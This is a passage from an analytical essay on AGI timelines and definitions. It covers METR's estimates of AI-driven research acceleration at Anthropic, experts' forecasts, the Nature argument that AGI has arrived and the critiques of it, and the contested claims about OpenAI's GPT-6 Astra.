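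It is weaker evidence about AGI in general, because a system could prove great theorems and still be unable to run a small office. Software can check a formal proof, as it could check METR's original tasks. An expert also chose a promising direction, and models did badly at choosing directions in METR's other tests.

### AI that improves AI

AI research matters more to the forecast than mathematics, because better AI could speed up the work that produces the next system. If each system speeds up the work enough, progress keeps accelerating. Researchers call the extreme version an "intelligence explosion". But progress might not accelerate if improvements become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

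In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version expressed this with less certainty, and METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold that summer.

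METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They think the company is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They attribute most of the speed-up to AI and are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

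The public evidence for this is limited. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. The main figure left is METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

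Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than that. Those using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Self-reports are often too generous, but a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI speeds up 55 per cent of the research process 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, such as waiting for experiments, the whole process takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Even with infinitely fast AI, the unchanged 45 per cent would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 2.2.

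Whether progress accelerates further therefore depends on how much of the unchanged part AI can take over. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident and that its understanding had changed several times. It also found that AI now mostly assists researchers rather than making important contributions by itself. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although it used its own models for the ratings.

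AI research has very probably sped up at one leading company, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. This supports the third premise better than anything available a year ago. There is much less evidence that the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups, and the part METR found most persuasive is secret.

### What forecasters expect

Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and in October he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He runs a company that is trying to build AGI, and he has admitted that he uses urgent language partly to make governments take it seriously.

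Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He later pushed his expected date back, but in November he wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine notes that these people belong to a small community and that even within it, most expect the worst risks in years rather than months.

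The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them reacted to the same METR report. But they shorten their forecasts after good results and lengthen them after disappointing ones, unlike promoters who only ever postpone their dates. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), for example, had thought that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. When they didn't, he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate but not much faster.

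In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel of experts, who gave much later dates. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, was 2047. Without that assumption, the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not must be somewhat later than 2050.

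Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If a system had an independent 99 per cent chance of meeting that standard in each of 100 occupations, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of meeting it in all of them. In practice, success in different occupations would tend to go together, so the effect would be smaller, but a single difficult occupation could still delay the date by years. Kokotajlo forecasts the automation of AI research, which needs much less breadth. Someone could consistently expect an intelligence explosion to start in 2027 and fizzle out, with AGI on the panel's definition arriving in 2045.

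The definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The panel answered before Astra, the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic, so some of its members may expect AGI sooner now. But people who study AI for a living have often been too optimistic, as Simon's 1957 predictions show, and the panel includes people with less at stake.

### From ability to economic effect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that even rapid gains in ability won't transform the economy quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and getting those products adopted, each of which has its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the building, reorganize the work and retrain their staff, as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and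 Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous and firms have to prove that a system is safe.

They also think that AI developers can't avoid these delays by building a smarter model. Much of the knowledge an organisation needs is unwritten, and a company can only learn whether a system works in a hospital by trying it there, slowly and under supervision. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that the models' failures on METR's open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

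This is a strong argument against expecting mass unemployment in 2028, but it has less to do with the date of AGI. By most definitions, a system that could do nearly any job would be AGI before anyone employed it. The speed of adoption matters only under an economic definition such as OpenAI's, and even OpenAI's refers to outperforming people at work, which a machine could do in tests before it replaced anyone.

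The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe may also matter least in AI research. The developers own the systems, know how to use them and don't need a regulator's permission to try them on their own code. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices the company charges customers, up 62 per cent in a month. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that heavy use doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and OpenAI's figures don't rule that out. But if a feedback loop is possible, it could start inside a few companies while most hospitals and law firms are still learning to use older models.

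## Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think AGI is already here, so they don't forecast its arrival. They agree with the sceptics about much of what current systems can and can't do, but set a lower threshold for AGI.

Microsoft researchers made a cautious claim of this kind in March 2023 in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They gave the model unusual problems, such as how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer was to lay the eggs on the book in three rows of three and rest the laptop on top. The researchers concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI, though it was bad at planning ahead. Outsiders couldn't check this properly because OpenAI never released that version. Microsoft had also invested billions in OpenAI.

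Later that year Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dropped the qualification. Musser explains that they based their claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They expected people to look back on these models as the first AGIs, much as we now regard ENIAC, a clumsy machine from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet; it would read far less than we do and reason better. That is a much higher standard than being as capable as a person, though it may be a good aim for research.

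### The argument in Nature

The fullest case that AGI has arrived is a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They say this requires both breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those areas).

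They don't set a threshold, because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. Instead they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes four things they think general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, and abilities beyond those of humans. No person is perfect or has mastered every subject, so it would be unfair to demand either from a machine.

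Chen and colleagues then argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people. We can't look inside someone's head to check that they understand, so we infer it from how they behave, talk and solve problems. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. They sort it into three tiers:

- The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level covers gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
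- The superhuman level covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that hardly any humans reach the third. Evidence for the first level includes a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the humans. GPT-4.5 did much worse when the researchers didn't tell it to play a particular character.

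### Their answers to objections

Critics say that LLMs make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and often state them confidently. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi objects that LLMs make quite different mistakes from people. Another reader adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers might be weak. This ability matters a lot in practice because it lets others know which answers to check.

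Critics object that LLMs need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master is as good as someone who took a year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Chen and colleagues are therefore rejecting his definition, not showing that LLMs meet it.

Another objection is that LLMs don't form goals of their own. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked, and they think such an oracle would still be intelligent. Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, wanted much more argument for this, since one plausible view is that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. The example also fits badly with Chen and colleagues' definition, because deciding what to work on is a cognitive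 task that people do all the time. Models did badly at a version of that task in METR's November tests.

Chen and colleagues similarly argue that intelligence does not depend on physical ability. They say that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. Hawking is a weak example because he could walk and talk normally until his early twenties. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues also define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it "anthropocentric bias" to count human tasks that involve movement. They could fix this by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as DeepMind's levels do.

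### Can behaviour show that something is intelligent?

In the same comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to defining intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says the size does not matter, because the table only has to be possible in principle.

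He is right that intelligence can't be the same thing as good behaviour. But Chen and colleagues also use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and for that purpose the system's size matters. A system that fits in a data centre can't have stored a reply to everything, so it has to work some replies out. Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent.

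Maudlin's other argument is better. In a grocery shop, a glance is normally enough to identify a piece of fruit, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Likewise, the fact that someone is human is relevant evidence about how to interpret their answers, and using it isn't prejudice.

Suppose that a generally intelligent system is five times as likely as one that is not to pass each of three independent tests. Passing all three multiplies the odds that a system is generally intelligent by 125 (5 × 5 × 5). Someone who started with odds of 1 to 10 ends up at 12.5 to 1 in favour, while someone who started at 1 to 1,000 ends up at 1 to 8 and is still doubtful. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about the same results, though enough good evidence should eventually lead them to agree. If the answers to all three tests had leaked into the training data, the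 tests would not be independent and the odds should move much less.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Edward Feser (2026), a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, argues that no amount of such evidence would be enough. He finds three faults in the definition that Chen and colleagues use. It is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". It lists things that intelligence lets people do, such as mathematics, but leaves out what intelligence is, which in his view is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. It is also too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellow metal, which would count pyrite as gold.

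Pyrite is a weaker example for Feser than it seems. It passes for gold only if colour is the sole test. A hammer flattens gold but shatters pyrite, and gold is almost four times as dense. People could tell the two apart long before anyone knew about protons because they tested several kinds of behaviour, the method Chen and colleagues recommend.

Feser also argues that we already know AI only simulates intelligence, because of how it works. A conjuror's methods can produce only the appearance of magic, however good the trick. In the same way, he says, a computer responds to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so a better program is only a more convincing simulation. But nerve cells also respond to the physical and chemical properties of signals and not to their meanings. If Feser's argument worked, it would seem to show that brains don't understand anything either.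 Feser can accept that brains alone don't understand anything, because he believes the human intellect is not purely material. So his argument is much less persuasive to anyone who thinks the brain does all our thinking.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature comment to functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. Feser and Chen disagree much more about that theory than about any particular model.

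Nature also published *AI and the human mind*, a letter in which Alfredo Vannacci (2026) of the University of Florence argues that people and LLMs are not comparable "black boxes". Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but we know that LLMs work by predicting tokens, and he thinks this explains what they do without invoking intelligence. He would accept that a system is AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

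People would fail this standard if neuroscientists fully explained how brains produce behaviour. "It predicts tokens" also explains little. It describes what developers trained the model to do, but not how the model solves a particular equation, just as "it evolved to survive" doesn't explain how a person solves one. Bergen himself told Johnson that developers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

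### Are the tests too easy?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the evidence that AGI has arrived. They argue that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions and that developers increasingly train models to pass them. They also say that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable ability in unfamiliar conditions, and that people who claim it has arrived have weakened the definition.

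Their best evidence is a study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as the people, but for different reasons. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. A benchmark that recorded only the final ratings would not have shown this difference.

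Other parts of their case are weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but productivity growth depends on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do. They also play down AI's work in mathematics as a fast way to search and recombine known techniques on isolated problems. That was a reasonable view of the results they discussed, but it is much harder to hold after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their history is also selective, because they treat economic definitions of AGI as a recent change, although Gubrud was already writing about replacing people at work in 1997.

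A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thinks the comparison with people is unfair because an AI has far more data, memory and energy. He likens it to claiming that we have achieved flight because a projectile fired from a huge cannon follows the path of a bird. This objection works only if AGI has to be efficient, which most definitions don't require. Airliners also use vastly more energy than birds, but they still fly.

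Someone else on the blog asks what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?" It could be the model, one conversation with the model, or everything a company runs. The answer affects what counts as evidence. Nobody would credit one person with the combined achievements of a university, and a claim about AGI should likewise be about one system.

### The claims of September 2026

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman said that people might one day look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler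 notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and said he would leave readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". His view that the change has been gradual is a personal opinion, and it is more modest than most of the headlines.

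Jensen Huang was less careful, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September and congratulating OpenAI. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips that Astra was trained on. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that his post promised many more of them.

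Huang had also said in March, on a podcast with Lex Fridman, that AGI had been achieved, but that time the claim came with a definition. According to Fortune, Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought an AI might do this with a briefly popular app. But R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By Fridman's definition, a system could count as AGI for making one successful app, even if it could do little else.

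Marcus has changed his test too. He co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in the argument with Huang he pointed to ten tasks he had drawn up with Brundage. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the market research firm Forrester, accuses him of moving the goalposts, because several of these tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right on this point. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Passing takes only eight of the ten, but most people would probably fail that as well. None of this supports Huang's position, since he still hasn't explained what he meant.

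Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AGI should show up in interest rates. He expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. Rates have risen since 2021, but Astra's release hardly affected them. The small reaction is useful evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but weak evidence about Astra's abilities, since investors could misjudge them or expect firms to adopt Astra slowly.

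### Applying the definitions to Astra

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, compared it with a long list of published tests. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for, may be too easy now, because developers can't explain in detail how an LLM produces most of what it writes. The list also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which a model without a robot can't attempt because the machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

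The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI's research than about Astra.

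The table applies the five main definitions of AGI to Astra alone.

| Definition | Met | Not met | Not tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward across all environments (Legg and Hutter) | – | – | The overall score, which Legg and Hutter say can only be approximated and for which they set no pass mark |
| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | The AGI Society notes that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | The AGI Society lists a score of only 62.7% with the Standard harness | Efficiency after counting Astra's training, which Chollet's definition requires |
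| At least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of tasks (DeepMind) | The AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure of 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems | – | Many other abilities, which the AGI Society says nobody has directly evaluated |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | – | – | All ten, since the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published stop at GPT-5 |
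| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | – | – | Reliability in real professional work, which Axios said remained to be seen |

This evidence doesn't establish that Astra fully meets any of the five definitions. Astra comes closest to meeting Chollet's, but ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplies most of that evidence, declines to call it AGI. Astra's other scores are hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI reports 41.4 per cent on the AutomationBench benchmark, but one can't tell whether this is good without knowing how people would do on it. In October, OpenAI's agents finished less than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests that the company's own definition is still some way from being met, though these figures cover only one kind of work.

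### Musk, LeCun and superintelligence

By November the debate had shifted to superintelligence. On 22 November, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Elon Musk posted that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed people to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses humans and speeds up technological change. El Cronista (2026) notes that he did not say which system he meant.

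LeCun replied that he had just learned we have superintelligence, but that we still don't have "level 5" self-driving, meaning cars that drive themselves anywhere in all conditions. He added that robots can't do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

Musk's claim is wrong on the usual definition, because one great proof can't show that AI exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. LeCun's examples are effective against Musk, but whether they also count against AGI depends on whether physical tasks matter. Driving is relevant either way, because it is mostly cognitive. A car already has a motor and brakes, and the hard part is understanding what is happening on the road and predicting what other people will do. Making a robot as dexterous as a child is a better example of a physical problem.

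### Which disagreements are about facts?

Even if Chen and Marcus had a complete record of everything Astra had ever done and agreed about all of it, they could still disagree about whether Astra was AGI. Chen would ask whether it was as generally competent as an individual person, with the usual human faults, while Marcus would ask whether it was reliable in unfamiliar conditions. They could end this part of the dispute by using a different word for each standard. Using separate words would also settle whether AGI needs a body, goals of its own, or the ability to write an excellent screenplay.

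Nobody has such a record, though, and people disagree about what it would contain. Marcus and his co-authors think that models that do well on benchmarks perform much worse when conditions change slightly. Researchers can test that claim on each new model, along with the claim that models are overconfident when the evidence is poor.

The argument about memory is partly about definitions and partly about facts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a model's use of context in place of long-term memory as a workaround. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, provided that it can learn from people and adapt to their needs. If notes worked as well as human memory over a year in a job, it would be hard to see why the difference mattered. Whether they do is a factual question that an employer could test.

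Feser's objection is different because he and Chen disagree about whether computation can ever amount to thought, which neither a complete record nor an agreed definition would settle. An employer could ignore that question, but someone deciding whether an AI deserves moral consideration might not be able to.

Brockman's offer to let readers decide for themselves is reasonable when it comes to defining AGI, but less so for the facts, because readers can't tell from a press briefing whether Astra could do most people's jobs.
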